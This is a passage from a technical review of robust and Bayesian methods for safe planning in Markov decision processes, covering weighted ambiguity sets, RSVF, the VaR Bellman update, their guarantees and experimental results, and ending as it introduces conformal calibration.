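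(nP + k)/(n + N),

where n is the smaller strength if the data conflict with the existing limits and the larger one otherwise. Using the smaller strength gives the data more weight. An action's lower limits all count as in conflict if any next state occurs less often than its lower limit, and its upper limits do if any next state occurs more often than its upper limit. An interval can even widen when only the upper limits conflict. Suppose an action has two possible next states, with intervals from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.1 to 0.6, and strengths of 5 and 10. If the first state occurs in four of five trials, its interval becomes 0.53 to 0.65.

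These intervals shrink much faster than Hoeffding's. In the experiments, the initial interval runs from 0.0001 to 0.9999, with strengths of 5 and 10. After an outcome occurs in 50 of 100 trials, the interval narrows to 0.455 to 0.545, whereas Hoeffding's 95% interval is 0.364 to 0.636. The updated width is about 10/(10 + N), which shrinks roughly as 1/N, while the error in an observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√N.

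Each limit of the interval is the posterior mean under one of the priors, so the interval measures how much the choice of prior still matters and leaves out the uncertainty within each posterior. If the true probability is ½, the interval contains it in about 63% of datasets after one update with 100 trials, and in about 7% after one update with 10,000. The interval still converges to the true probability, but it has no PAC guarantee at any fixed confidence level.

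Suilen and colleagues tested the method on six problems, including a 10 × 10 grid and a bandit with 99 actions, and repeated each experiment 100 times. They assumed the planner knows which transitions are possible. On every problem, policies from the linearly updating intervals became optimal first, although Hoeffding intervals did about as well on two of them. The error noted earlier in the Hoeffding formula limits what this comparison can show. The estimated worst-case performance was usually but not always below the policy's true performance. These results are averages, so they don't show how often individual runs overestimated their policy's performance.

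The method's clearest advantage is in environments that change. The prior normally grows stronger as data accumulate, so Suilen and colleagues cap its strength to let recent observations outweigh it. In one test, the agent must move along a chain of 30 states, and the transition probabilities of two actions swap after 100 to 100,000 runs through the chain. Linearly updating intervals were the only method to find the optimal policy both before and after the swap. Lower caps made them adapt faster but converge more slowly while the environment stayed the same.

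## Shaping the ambiguity set to the value function

An ordinary L1 ball limits errors in every next state's probability equally, even though some of these errors hardly affect the return. Behzadian and colleagues proposed in 2021 to reshape the ball so that it allows larger errors in those probabilities and only smaller ones where errors would reduce the return most. The reshaped set must still contain the true transition vector with the required probability, so the earlier safety proof applies unchanged.

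### The span and the loss bound

For one state and action, let z = r + γv̂ list the reward plus the discounted robust value of each possible next state. In these terms, the span of the ambiguity set is

β(s,a) = max over p₁, p₂ in 𝒫(s,a) of (p₁ − p₂)ᵀz.

If the set contains the true model with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, and δ is below ½, the loss bound that Behzadian and colleagues prove reads

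0 ≤ y⋆ − ρ̂ ≤ β/(1 − γ),

where ρ̂ is the optimal robust return, y⋆ the percentile optimum and β the largest span over all states and actions.

To see why, take any model in the set and the best policy for that model. In each state, the robust planner could have chosen that policy's action, so v̂(s) is at least the action's worst value over the set. Under the chosen model, the action's value exceeds this worst value by at most β. Summed over discounted steps, the policy's return under that model therefore exceeds ρ̂ by at most β + γβ + γ²β + …, or β/(1 − γ). So with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, no policy returns more than ρ̂ + β/(1 − γ). By definition, some policy returns y⋆ or more with probability at least 1 − δ. These two events must overlap when δ is below ½, so y⋆ can't exceed ρ̂ + β/(1 − γ).

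The set's volume doesn't appear in the bound. A set can extend far in directions that leave pᵀz unchanged without lowering the guarantee, which is why the two sets in the three-outcome example gave such different guarantees despite having similar volumes.

### Choosing the weights

Behzadian and colleagues reshape the ball by giving each next state i a weight wᵢ. The weighted L1 and L∞ sets contain the probability vectors that satisfy, respectively,

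Σ wᵢ|pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| ≤ ψ and max over i of wᵢ|pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| ≤ ψ.

A large weight means that changing a state's probability uses up more of the adversary's budget ψ.

Minimising the span directly is difficult, so the method minimises an upper bound on it. The changes in probability sum to zero, so subtracting a constant λ from every value doesn't affect the change in expected value. For the L1 set, that change is at most ψ times the largest |zᵢ − λ|/wᵢ. The span is at most twice this amount, because two members of the set can deviate in opposite directions. For the L∞ set, a sum over the states replaces the maximum.

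Multiplying all the weights and the radius by the same number leaves the set unchanged, so the method requires the squared weights to add up to 1. The weights that minimise the bound are then

L1 set: wᵢ = |zᵢ − λ| / √(Σ |zⱼ − λ|²)

L∞ set: wᵢ = |zᵢ − λ|^(1/3) / √(Σ |zⱼ − λ|^(2/3)).

The two formulas are easy to confuse because the 2021 algorithm labels each one by the dual of the norm that defines its set, and L1 and L∞ are duals of each other. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* and this report label each formula by the set's own norm.

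If the next states have values 1 to 5 and the centre λ is 3, their distances from the centre are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. The L1 weights are 0.63, 0.32, 0, 0.32 and 0.63, and the L∞ weights are 0.55, 0.44, 0, 0.44 and 0.55.

The zero weight means the set places no direct limit on the probability of the middle state. The adversary gains little from this freedom, because any probability it adds there must come from another state. In the L1 set, moving one unit of probability from the state worth 5 to the state worth 3 uses 0.63 of the budget and lowers the expected value by 2. Moving it to the state worth 1 uses 1.26 and lowers the expected value by 4. Both moves lower the expected value by 3.16 per unit of budget. In an unweighted ball, the two moves use the same amount of budget, so the adversary always chooses the more harmful one.

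An infinite weight forbids any change. Behzadian and colleagues use it for transitions that the prior rules out.

### Restoring the coverage

The algorithm first solves the ordinary MDP with the posterior mean probabilities, which gives a nominal value function v′. It calculates the weights for each state and action from r + γv′, then recomputes the radius with those weights fixed. The Bayesian version computes the radius from posterior draws, as it would for an unweighted credible region, but uses weighted distances. Finally, the algorithm solves the robust MDP over the new sets.

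Recomputing the radius is essential because the weight formulas don't account for coverage. Fixing the sum of the squared weights is only a rough way to stop the set from shrinking, and Behzadian and colleagues know of no tractable method that optimises the weights while enforcing coverage. The new radius restores coverage for any weights, so a poor estimate of the value function can lower the guaranteed return but doesn't invalidate the Bayesian guarantee. If the rewards change later, the old set remains valid, but its shape may no longer suit the problem.

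The table shows how much each 95% credible set lowers the expected next value in the earlier one-step example, where 100 samples divide equally among five next states and the prior is uniform. The calculation uses a normal approximation. The second column of figures is for a case where four next states are worth 0 and the fifth is worth −5.

| Set | Values 1 to 5 | Values 0, 0, 0, 0, −5 |
|---|---|---|
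| Unweighted L1 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Weighted L1, λ halfway between highest and lowest values | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Weighted L1, λ at the median | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Unweighted L∞ | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Weighted L∞, λ at the median | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Posterior quantile, with no set | 0.23 | 0.33 |

For the values 1 to 5, the weighted L1 set removes nearly two-thirds of the excess over the posterior quantile. Some excess remains because the radius depends on the sizes of the errors, not their signs. A posterior draw with large errors therefore increases the radius even when those errors cancel in the expected value.

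The better norm depends on the value function. Behzadian and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that favours L1 when the sum of the values' absolute distances from their mean exceeds a threshold of √S times the largest distance from their median. For the values 1 to 5, the sum is 6 and the threshold is 4.5, so the rule selects L1. For the second set, the sum is 8 and the threshold is 11.2, so it selects L∞. In one-step tests with the same two sets of values, Behzadian, Russel and Petrik (2019), in *High-Confidence Policy Optimization*, also found that L∞ sets can do better in the second case.

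The choice of λ can matter just as much. In the second case, the halfway point of −2.5 is equally far from 0 and −5, so every next state gets the same L1 weight and the set keeps its original shape. The 2021 paper by Behzadian and colleagues also tests a second-order cone program that chooses λ to minimise the bound for the L1 set. The solution is the mean of the values. In all ten comparisons reported in the appendix at δ = 0.05, this program gave a lower guarantee than the simple formula. For example, the guarantees on a machine-replacement problem were −42.0 with uniform weights, −28.4 with the program and −23.7 with the formula. A smaller bound on the span at a fixed radius therefore doesn't ensure a better guarantee once the radius changes.

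### Results on five problems

Behzadian and colleagues measure the loss as (ρ̄ − ρ̂)/|ρ̄|, where ρ̄ is the best return in the posterior mean model. Even an ideal method may not reach zero loss, because ρ̄ can be higher than y⋆. Each cell shows the loss with uniform weights, then with optimised weights, at δ = 0.05.

| Problem | Bayesian L1 | Bayesian L∞ | Frequentist L1 | Frequentist L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
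| RiverSwim | 0.60 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.31 | 0.80 → 0.53 | 0.76 → 0.43 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 → 0.41 | 1.56 → 0.39 | 5.83 → 1.05 | 3.45 → 0.94 |
| Population growth | 5.24 → 1.84 | 5.50 → 3.10 | 5.66 → 5.55 | 5.65 → 5.56 |
| Inventory | 0.97 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.87 | 1.05 → 0.99 | 1.05 → 0.96 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 → 0.12 | 0.76 → 0.19 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.69 |

The paper reports that the loss falls by a geometric mean factor of 2.8 in the Bayesian setting and 1.6 in the frequentist one, which matches the L1 columns. Without the machine replacement problem, the frequentist average is only about 1.1. In the Bayesian setting, every problem except inventory improves substantially. The inventory guarantee rises from 3.6 to 15.0 but is still less than a tenth of the nominal return of 163.

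Behzadian and colleagues attribute the gains to both better policies and tighter bounds. The tables don't show how much each contributed, because they list guarantees and not the policies' true returns.

Some details of these experiments are uncertain. For cart-pole, the returns in the appendix imply Bayesian L1 losses of 0.66 and 0.26 instead of 0.77 and 0.12, which would reduce the average improvement from 2.8 to about 2.3 times. According to the appendix, the Bayesian sets used only 20 posterior draws. With so few, the algorithm would use the largest distance at both δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, and the two guarantees would be nearly the same. But they differ considerably (33,887 and 25,252 on RiverSwim with uniform weights), so the 20 is probably a misprint. If it is correct, the radii are too small for 95% confidence.

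Weighting also did better in the 2019 experiments, which used 10,000 draws and 100 samples per state-action pair. On RiverSwim at 95% confidence, it raised the Bayesian L1 guarantee from 1,152 to 15,814. The best policy for the true model returned 56,687, so weighting closed about a quarter of the gap. The 2021 figures for the same problem imply a reduction of more than half.

### Weighted sets without a prior

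Frequentist sets need a concentration inequality for each weighted norm. For n samples per pair, the 2021 paper derives a condition on the radius for each norm:

L∞ set: 2SA Σ exp(−2nψ²/wᵢ²) ≤ δ

L1 set: 2SA Σ 2^(S−i) exp(−nψ²/(2wᵢ²)) ≤ δ.

The L1 sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, with the weights sorted from largest to smallest. (The paper prints both inequalities reversed, but its proofs support the direction given here.) The left-hand sides fall as ψ grows, so a bisection search quickly finds the smallest valid radius.

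The L1 condition follows the derivation for the standard L1 ball, except that the largest weight in each subset of next states now sets the range in Hoeffding's inequality. State i has the largest weight in 2^(S−i) subsets, so half of all subsets contain the state with the largest weight, w₁. The first term of the sum alone therefore requires

ψ ≥ w₁ √((2/n) log(SA2^S/δ)),

which is w₁ times the radius of the standard L1 ball. Every vector in the standard ball satisfies the weighted constraint at this radius, so the weighted set contains the whole standard ball and can't give a higher guarantee. Behzadian and colleagues tightened the inequality by a factor of two in their 2019 experiments, but on a problem the size of RiverSwim this reduces the radius by less than 4%.

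The L∞ condition allows slightly more improvement. On RiverSwim, it can tighten the limit on a single probability by at most 12% compared with uniform weights.

Neither inequality easily explains why the frequentist losses fell so far on RiverSwim and machine replacement. The infinite weights for impossible transitions are a likely cause. Behzadian and colleagues describe setting them as a step in optimising the weights, so the sets with uniform weights may not have used the same information. Ruling out transitions helps most when each action can reach only a few states, and it may also explain some of the Bayesian gains.

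A frequentist planner also has to obtain the weights from separate data, because both inequalities treat the weights as fixed before the samples that determine p̄ and ψ are collected. Weights computed from those same samples may be largest where p̄ is least accurate. The Bayesian version avoids this problem because its coverage probability is conditional on the whole log.

The paper is unclear about whether reusing the data compromises its guarantees. The published version states that the weights need a separate dataset, then reports that reusing one dataset "empirically does compromise the percentile guarantees". It uses "However" to contrast this finding with the requirement, so the intended wording was probably "does not compromise". The results tables don't give violation rates, so they don't support either reading.

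Keeping the datasets separate need not increase the radius much. The weights require only a rough value function, which could come from an older log or a simulator. If the planner has just one log and sets aside a tenth of it for the weights, the radius grows by about 5%, compared with 41% for an even split.

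## Guarantees without confidence regions

Even a well-shaped ball keeps some slack as long as it has to contain the whole transition vector with the required probability. Petrik and Russell drop that requirement. Safety needs only one inequality per state, for the action a that the policy takes there:

min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of pᵀv̂ ≤ p⋆(s,a)ᵀv̂.

A set can satisfy this with the required probability even if it almost certainly excludes p⋆.

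### Moving the value function outside the probability

Let α be the failure probability allowed at one state-action pair, and D the recorded dataset. If the ambiguity set contains p⋆ with posterior probability 1 − α, then

P[ for every v: min over p in 𝒫 of pᵀv ≤ p⋆ᵀv | D ] ≥ 1 − α.

A single event protects every value function at once. Petrik and Russell point out that a weaker condition is enough:

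for every v: P[ min over p in 𝒫 of pᵀv ≤ p⋆ᵀv | D ] ≥ 1 − α.

Here each value function has its own event, and different events may fail for different values of p⋆.

Suppose an action has five possible next states and the posterior is normal. An ellipsoid that extends 1.64 posterior standard deviations in every direction meets the weaker condition at α = 0.05, because for every v, the lowest value of pᵀv over the ellipsoid is 1.64 standard deviations of pᵀv below its mean. But the ellipsoid contains p⋆ with only 39% probability. In the other 61% of cases, the bound fails for some value function, though the probability that it fails for any particular one is 5%.

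The planner needs protection only at v̂, so it can relax the condition further and require the inequality for that one vector.

### Why the change is free only for a Bayesian

A Bayesian guarantee conditions on the dataset, so v̂ is a fixed vector and only p⋆ is random. A condition that holds for every fixed v therefore holds for v̂, even though v̂ comes from the same data. The planner can try many value functions before choosing one without weakening the guarantee.

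In the frequentist setting, v̂ depends on the dataset, so a bound that holds for each fixed v doesn't automatically hold for v̂. The distribution-free methods therefore needed sample splitting or a leave-one-out argument.

The Bayesian argument relies on the prior, as a simple example shows. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the planner has separate data and a 95% lower bound for each. It picks the action with the highest bound. Because the actions are equally good, that bound is too high whenever any of the ten bounds is, which happens on about 40% of datasets. A Bayesian planner with a separate flat prior for each action computes nearly the same bounds and picks the same action, but calculates only a 5% probability that its bound is too high.

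The 5% is correct on average if the actions' values are independent draws from the prior, because the action that looks best is usually better than most of the others. If all ten actions have the same value, the 5% is wrong, and more data doesn't help. So only a planner who accepts the prior can make the change without a drawback.

In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gupta (2015) describes an inventory manager who stocks many products and has an accurate prior for their demand. A Bayesian guarantee limits the share of products that run out of stock among those with identical sales records, but only a frequentist guarantee limits that share among products with identical true demand.

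### Gupta's sets for a single decision

Gupta had already shown, for problems with a single decision, that a useful ambiguity set need not be a confidence region. The decision-maker chooses x subject to a constraint g(θ,x) ≤ 0, where θ is a vector of d unknown parameters. A set meets the posterior guarantee if each x that satisfies the constraint for every θ in the set also satisfies it for the true θ with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. This probability bound applies to each x separately, just as the bound in the weaker condition above applies to each v separately.

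For constraints that are concave in θ, a smallest convex set with this guarantee exists in the limit of large samples, and every other convex set with the guarantee contains it. With a normal posterior, it is the ellipsoid that extends Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) standard deviations in every direction, where Φ⁻¹ is the standard normal quantile function. A smallest set may not exist for a finite sample, but Gupta constructs tractable sets that exceed the limiting one by at most a small constant factor.

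Sets that give the frequentist guarantee for all concave constraints are larger in some directions by a factor that grows at least as fast as √d. If the unknown parameters are the probabilities of a known, finite list of outcomes, sets based on φ-divergences (which include the KL regions) are too large by a factor of at least this order in every direction.

The result depends on concavity. A set that has to give the same guarantee for even one particular convex quadratic function must be about as large as the usual confidence regions. Such a function can measure the squared distance of θ from its estimate, so the set must cover errors in every direction.

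The expected next value pᵀv is linear in p, so it meets the condition. The return over several steps generally does not, because it contains products such as p₁p₂, the probability of passing through two uncertain states in succession. Petrik and Russell note that Gupta's sets don't readily apply to robust MDPs. Working with one Bellman update at a time restores linearity but requires treating states separately.

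Gupta also proves that, under mild conditions, decisions based on the smaller sets satisfy the true constraint with high frequentist probability as the amount of data grows. This is plausible because the chosen decision stabilizes with more data and becomes nearly independent of the sampling errors. In portfolio experiments with real and simulated data, the smaller sets often performed well by frequentist standards even with moderate sample sizes, and could significantly outperform existing sets.

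Later research on single decisions pursues both ideas behind these sets. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, use the structure of the cost to design the set, while Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, optimise the worst case over sets informed by a posterior. The cost function is given in a single-decision problem, but the value function that takes its place in an MDP depends on the ambiguity set the planner is trying to build.

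### RSVF, step by step

Petrik and Russell deal with this circularity by alternating between the two. They call their algorithm RSVF, for "robustification with sensible value functions". For each state-action pair and value function v, it uses posterior draws to find the highest number g(v) that satisfies

P[ g(v) ≤ p⋆ᵀv | D ] ≥ 1 − δ/(SA).

Let K(v) be the set of probability vectors p with pᵀv ≤ g(v). An ambiguity set satisfies the safety inequality at v with the required probability if and only if it contains at least one member of K(v). The algorithm then works as follows:

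1. Choose an initial value function and put it on a list.
2. For each state-action pair, find the smallest L1 ball that intersects K(v) for every v on the list. The centre of the ball is free to move, and a linear program finds both the centre and the radius.
3. Solve the robust MDP over these balls to get a policy and its robust value function v̂.
4. Check whether every ball intersects K(v̂). If so, stop and return the policy and its robust return. Otherwise, add v̂ to the list and go back to step 2.

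The first round has only one value function, so each ball shrinks to a single point of K(v) and the robust MDP becomes an ordinary MDP with one pessimistic model. The program as printed allows any point of K(v), including one whose expected value is far below g(v), so an implementation should choose a point whose expected value equals g(v).

Petrik and Russell illustrate the second step with the earlier three-state example, where the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 4, 3 and 6. At 90% confidence for one pair, the posterior quantiles of the expected value are about 0.29 for the value function (0, 0, 1) and 0.55 for (2, 1, 0). The lowest expected values over a ball with centre (0, 0.63, 0.37) and radius 0.16 match these quantiles, whereas the credible region needs a radius of about 0.5.

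The small ball is far from the likely models. Its centre is 0.80 from the posterior mean and 0.86 from the true vector (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), about five times the radius in both cases. The guarantee covers the two value functions on the list, but the ball could give a badly wrong bound for a third. Step 4 checks for this.

Adding value functions can enlarge the ball, but never beyond the radius of the credible region at the same confidence level. The credible region intersects K(v) for every v, so it is always a candidate in step 2.

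With posterior probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy's value is at least its robust value in every state. Running more rounds doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the final value function v̂ is fixed given the data. Unlike a credible region, the final ambiguity set provides the guarantee only for the returned policy. If a manager chooses a different policy, the planner has to repeat the check for that policy's value function.

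#### Making the algorithm stop

Step 4 is not guaranteed to succeed, because each new set of balls can produce a value function that the current list doesn't protect. Petrik and Russell suggest stopping after a chosen number of rounds and using credible regions for the pairs that still fail. Replacing those balls changes v̂, so pairs that passed before may now fail. The planner has to solve the robust MDP again and repeat the check, replacing the balls for any pairs that fail. This takes at most SA replacements, because a credible region passes the check for any value function.

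Allowing a small tolerance also makes the algorithm stop. All the value functions lie in a bounded region, so after enough rounds some new v̂ must be within ε of one already on the list. Every ball then violates the requirement for v̂ by at most 2ε, and subtracting 2γε/(1 − γ) from the robust return restores the guarantee. The algorithm could need a very large number of rounds to stop in a problem with many states.

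#### Violation rates

RSVF reached the intended violation rate of about 5% in the earlier one-step problem, where it ran for a single round with the value function given in advance. On RiverSwim and the population model, it gave tighter guarantees than credible regions did, but its violation rate was 0%. Petrik and Russell conclude that RSVF is still too conservative.

This is largely because δ is divided among the state-action pairs. RiverSwim has 12 pairs, so at δ = 0.05 each bound lies about 2.6 posterior standard deviations below the mean. If the posterior is accurate and all the uncertainty comes from one state, the return has about a 0.4% chance of falling below the guarantee. If six states contribute equally and independently, the guarantee lies 6.5 standard deviations below the mean return, so violations practically never occur. In either case, the most likely number of violations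 in 100 trials is zero.

### The VaR Bellman update

RSVF looks for a set whose worst case is close to the posterior quantile of the next value. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* puts the quantile directly into the Bellman update:

(T_α v)(s) = max over a of VaR_α[ p̃(s,a)ᵀ(r(s,a) + γv) ].

Here p̃(s,a) is a random draw from the posterior, and VaR_α is the level that the next value reaches or exceeds with probability 1 − α. The reward r(s,a) can be a vector with one entry for each next state.

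This update is a contraction because raising every entry of v by c raises the result by exactly γc, and raising any entry never lowers the result. Repeated updates therefore converge to a unique value function v̂, so the method does not need a list of value functions or a stopping test that might never succeed.

#### Why α has to be δ/S

Let v̂(π) be the fixed point when the action in each state is held at π(s), and let ṽ(π) be the policy's value function in a random model from the posterior. If α = δ/S, every deterministic policy satisfies

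P[ v̂(π) ≤ ṽ(π) in every state | D ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof sums a failure probability of δ/S over the states and then applies the same argument as for robust MDPs. Only the actions that π takes matter, so the sum has S terms, compared with SA in RSVF. The robust return is therefore a lower bound on the percentile criterion.

Setting α equal to δ would be unsafe. Suppose a route passes through ten states, each with an independent 4% posterior probability of containing a trap. A 5% quantile ignores every trap because each one's probability is below 5%, yet the route has a 34% chance of containing at least one. With α = 0.5%, the update assumes that all ten traps are present, which is safe but far more cautious than the posterior requires.

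#### No state-by-state guarantee can be higher

For a given α, the VaR update gives the highest guarantee of any rectangular set that protects each state-action pair at v̂ with posterior probability 1 − α. The worst value over such a set can't exceed the posterior quantile, so T̂v̂ ≤ T_α v̂. Since T̂v̂ = v̂, this gives v̂ ≤ T_α v̂, and repeating the VaR update shows that v̂ is no higher than the VaR fixed point.

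This covers credible regions, weighted sets with full coverage, and RSVF's final sets, provided they use the same α. If RSVF started from the VaR fixed point with the same α and chose points where pᵀv̂ = g(v̂), it would stop after one round. The resulting guarantee would come from an ordinary MDP with a single pessimistic model.

#### The sampling algorithm

The planner draws M complete models from the posterior and uses the same models in every pass. In each pass, it computes the next value of every state-action pair under all M models and takes the α-quantile of those M values. It then assigns each state the highest quantile among its actions. It stops when no state's value changes by more than ε(1 − γ)/γ, which guarantees that the result is within ε of the fixed point for those M models.

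One pass takes about S²AM operations, plus the time to find the quantiles. With 50 states, five actions and 1,000 draws, S²AM is 12.5 million. If rewards are at most 1 in absolute value, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the number of passes is at most 66.

The extreme quantile is harder to estimate. With 50 states and δ = 0.05, α is 0.001, so 1,000 draws leave only about one below the quantile. The paper shows that an error of at most ε with probability 1 − ζ requires about

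M = log(2/ζ) / (2η²ε²)

draws, where η is the density of the next value at the quantile. For a normal posterior, keeping the error within a tenth of a standard deviation with 95% probability would take 16 million draws. The usual large-sample approximation for a quantile gives about 34,000. The difference arises because the paper's proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which is very loose for such extreme quantiles.

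A planner willing to assume a normal posterior can avoid estimating the quantile from individual draws. With w = r(s,a) + γv and Σ the posterior covariance matrix of p̃(s,a), the quantile is

p̄ᵀw − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)√(wᵀΣw).

### The three-outcome example again

The earlier example with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1 has a closed-form answer. Under its Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior, the probability q of the bad outcome has a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 20, so

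P[ q ≤ x ] = 1 − (1 − x)²⁰.

Setting this equal to 0.8 gives x = 1 − 0.2^(1/20), or 0.0773. The expected reward is 0.25 − 1.25q, which at q = 0.0773 equals the earlier percentile value of 0.153.

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports 0.17, and Behzadian and colleagues report 0.16 for their shaped set. Both values are too high, because the expected reward falls below 0.17 with probability 27% and below 0.16 with probability 22%, and the allowed probability is 20%. An estimate of the percentile from 100 posterior draws has a standard error of about 0.012, so sampling error could explain both figures.

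The VaR update doesn't need to construct an ambiguity set, but the paper shows that it is equivalent to a robust MDP with the sets

{ p : pᵀw ≥ VaR_α[p̃ᵀw] }, where w = r(s,a) + γv̂.

In the example, this set contains every vector that gives the bad outcome a probability of at most 0.077. It covers 15% of all possible probability vectors, compared with about 8% for the L1 ball, and both sets contain the true vector with 80% posterior probability. Although this set is larger, it guarantees a much higher reward because it limits only the error that affects the reward.

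A tight set therefore doesn't have to exclude the true model. It is tight because it is built for one value function, and it can be useless for others. In the three-state example, the set for (0, 0, 1) requires only that the third state has a probability of at least 0.29. For the value function (2, 1, 0), the adversary can put all the probability on the third state, so the set guarantees only 0, even though the posterior quantile is 0.55.

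### How much farther a credible region extends

To compare sizes without fixing a value function, the paper takes the intersection of the VaR sets for all value functions. With plenty of data and a normal posterior, this intersection is Gupta's ellipsoid, which extends Φ⁻¹(1 − α) standard deviations in every direction. The factor by which every credible region extends farther in at least one direction is the one given earlier, at least

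√(χ²(S − 1, 1 − α)) / Φ⁻¹(1 − α).

The probability that an ellipsoid extending k standard deviations contains the true vector equals the probability that a chi-squared variable with S − 1 degrees of freedom is at most k². If k² is below the 1 − α quantile of that distribution, the ellipsoid and every set inside it have posterior probability below 1 − α. A 1 − α credible region must therefore extend outside the ellipsoid.

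The table gives this factor for different numbers of possible next states. The last column shows how often the smaller ellipsoid contains the true vector.

| Next states | Factor at α = 0.05 | Factor at α = 0.05/S | Posterior probability of the VaR ellipsoid at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 74% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 39% |
| 50 | 5.0 | 3.0 | practically 0% |

One sentence in the paper describes this number as the ratio of the VaR radius to the credible-region radius, which is backwards. The theorem and the sentence that follows give the ratio correctly.

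The factor is smaller at δ/S than at 0.05 because higher confidence widens the VaR ellipsoid proportionally more. The gain in a real problem also depends on the number of next states possible under the posterior, which may be far below the number of states in the MDP.

### The loss that remains

Let ρ̂ be the robust return from the VaR update with α = δ/S, and y⋆ the percentile optimum. The paper proves that y⋆ − ρ̂ is at most

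(1/(1 − γ)) × max over s, a of ( VaR_(1−(1−δ)/S)[p̃ᵀw] − VaR_(δ/S)[p̃ᵀw] ).

The bracket is the distance between a high and a low quantile of the next value. It plays the same role as the span in the bound for robust MDPs, and it shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the amount of data.

With 50 states, δ = 0.05 and a normal posterior, the bracket is about 5.2 standard deviations. In the earlier example, a policy visits 50 states equally often and their errors are independent. The VaR update subtracts 3.1 standard deviations from the next value in every state, but the policy's own 5% quantile requires subtracting only 0.23. The actual loss is therefore about 2.9/(1 − γ) standard deviations, a little over half the bound. An elliptical credible region subtracts up to 9.2 standard deviations, so the VaR update removes about two-thirds of the excess over 0.23.

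The remaining conservatism comes from protecting each state separately. The paper names this as the method's main limitation. It considers it infeasible to account for correlations between states in a tractable VaR update, because the percentile criterion isn't convex. It suggests Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), the average of the outcomes in the worst tail, as a possible alternative. CVaR is never higher than the VaR, so it would keep the lower bound.

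Once a policy is chosen, the planner can avoid much of this loss by drawing new models from the joint posterior, calculating the policy's return in each and reporting a low quantile of those returns. This needs no rectangular set and no division of δ among states. With 1,000 new draws and δ = 0.05, the 39th-lowest return is at or below the true 5% quantile with about 95% probability. The planner can still use the robust MDP or VaR update to find a policy, without having to report the pessimistic return it gives.

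### Results on four problems

A NeurIPS reviewer of Petrik and Russell's paper asked why a planner with an accurate prior should use robustness instead of maximising the average return over the posterior. The policy with the highest average return can differ from the one with the highest low-quantile return. The 2023 experiments with the VaR update help show when this difference matters, because they include a soft-robust baseline that maximises average return over plausible models.

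RiverSwim has five states and two actions in these tests, the inventory problem has 30 of each, and the two pest-control problems each have 50 states and five actions. The pest-control problems differ only in the number of posterior samples. The scores are the 5th-percentile returns described earlier, so they measure how well the policies perform, not how tight their guarantees are. Higher is better, and the figures after ± give 95% confidence intervals.

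| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, small | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR from samples | 68.5 ± 5.1 | 458 ± 1 | −3,102 ± 430 | −4,577 ± 147 |
| VaR, normal formula | 67.3 ± 0 | 453 ± 0 | −4,006 ± 9 | −4,570 ± 39 |
| Credible L1 | 67.3 ± 0 | 370 ± 0 | −5,615 ± 80 | −6,013 ± 1,178 |
| Credible L∞ | 67.3 ± 0 | 199 ± 39 | −7,909 ± 42 | −9,034 ± 84 |
| Weighted credible L1 | 67.9 ± 3.8 | 454 ± 4 | −5,290 ± 1,084 | −5,408 ± 225 |
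| Weighted credible L∞ | 67.3 ± 0 | 199 ± 39 | −7,712 ± 56 | −8,378 ± 126 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 ± 1.5 | 461 ± 0 | −3,647 ± 95 | −6,933 ± 154 |
| Hoeffding | 51.5 ± 6.1 | 0 ± 0 | −8,648 ± 60 | −9,127 ± 141 |
| Weighted Hoeffding | 50.8 ± 4.6 | 0 ± 0 | −8,640 ± 2 | −9,164 ± 14 |

The VaR method has its clearest advantage on the pest-control problems. On the larger sample, it reduces the loss by 24% compared with the ordinary L1 credible region and by 15% compared with the weighted one. On the smaller sample, the reductions are 45% and 41%. On RiverSwim, the credible regions do about as well as the VaR method. On inventory, weighting the L1 region raises the result from 370 to 454, close to the VaR method's 458.

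The soft-robust policy scores slightly higher than the VaR policy on inventory, even though it isn't optimized for the 5th percentile. In that problem, the policy that performs well on average also does well in unfavourable models. On the larger pest-control sample, the soft-robust policy's loss is about 50% greater than the VaR policy's. The soft-robust method also provides no probabilistic guarantee.

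The comparison changes at lower confidence levels. At δ = 0.15, the VaR method still leads on both pest-control problems and is comparable to the soft-robust method on inventory. At δ = 0.3, the soft-robust method does better on RiverSwim and the larger pest-control sample. The paper suggests that maximising the average works better when the user needs less protection.

The confidence intervals reflect the choice of posterior models, but not how the results would vary with a new log of transitions. For each problem, the experiment builds a posterior from one log and trains repeatedly on random selections of 80% of the posterior models. The held-out models come from the same posterior, so the scores also can't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

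## Sets calibrated on held-out data and model ensembles

The methods so far start from transition counts or from a posterior built on them. A robot that plans from camera images has no useful counts, because it hardly ever sees the same image twice, and no standard inequality bounds the errors of its neural network model. Researchers in this setting instead size their sets with conformal prediction, which measures a model's errors on data kept out of training, or with ensemble methods, which train several models and measure how much their predictions differ.

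### How conformal calibration works

Suppose a model f predicts an outcome y from an input x. The planner chooses a score s(x,y) that is high when the prediction is poor, such as |y − f(x)|, and computes it for n held-out cases. For an allowed miss rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest of these scores, with

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The prediction set for a new input contains every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold. With 99 held-out cases and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the set extends in each direction from f(x) by the 95th smallest error.

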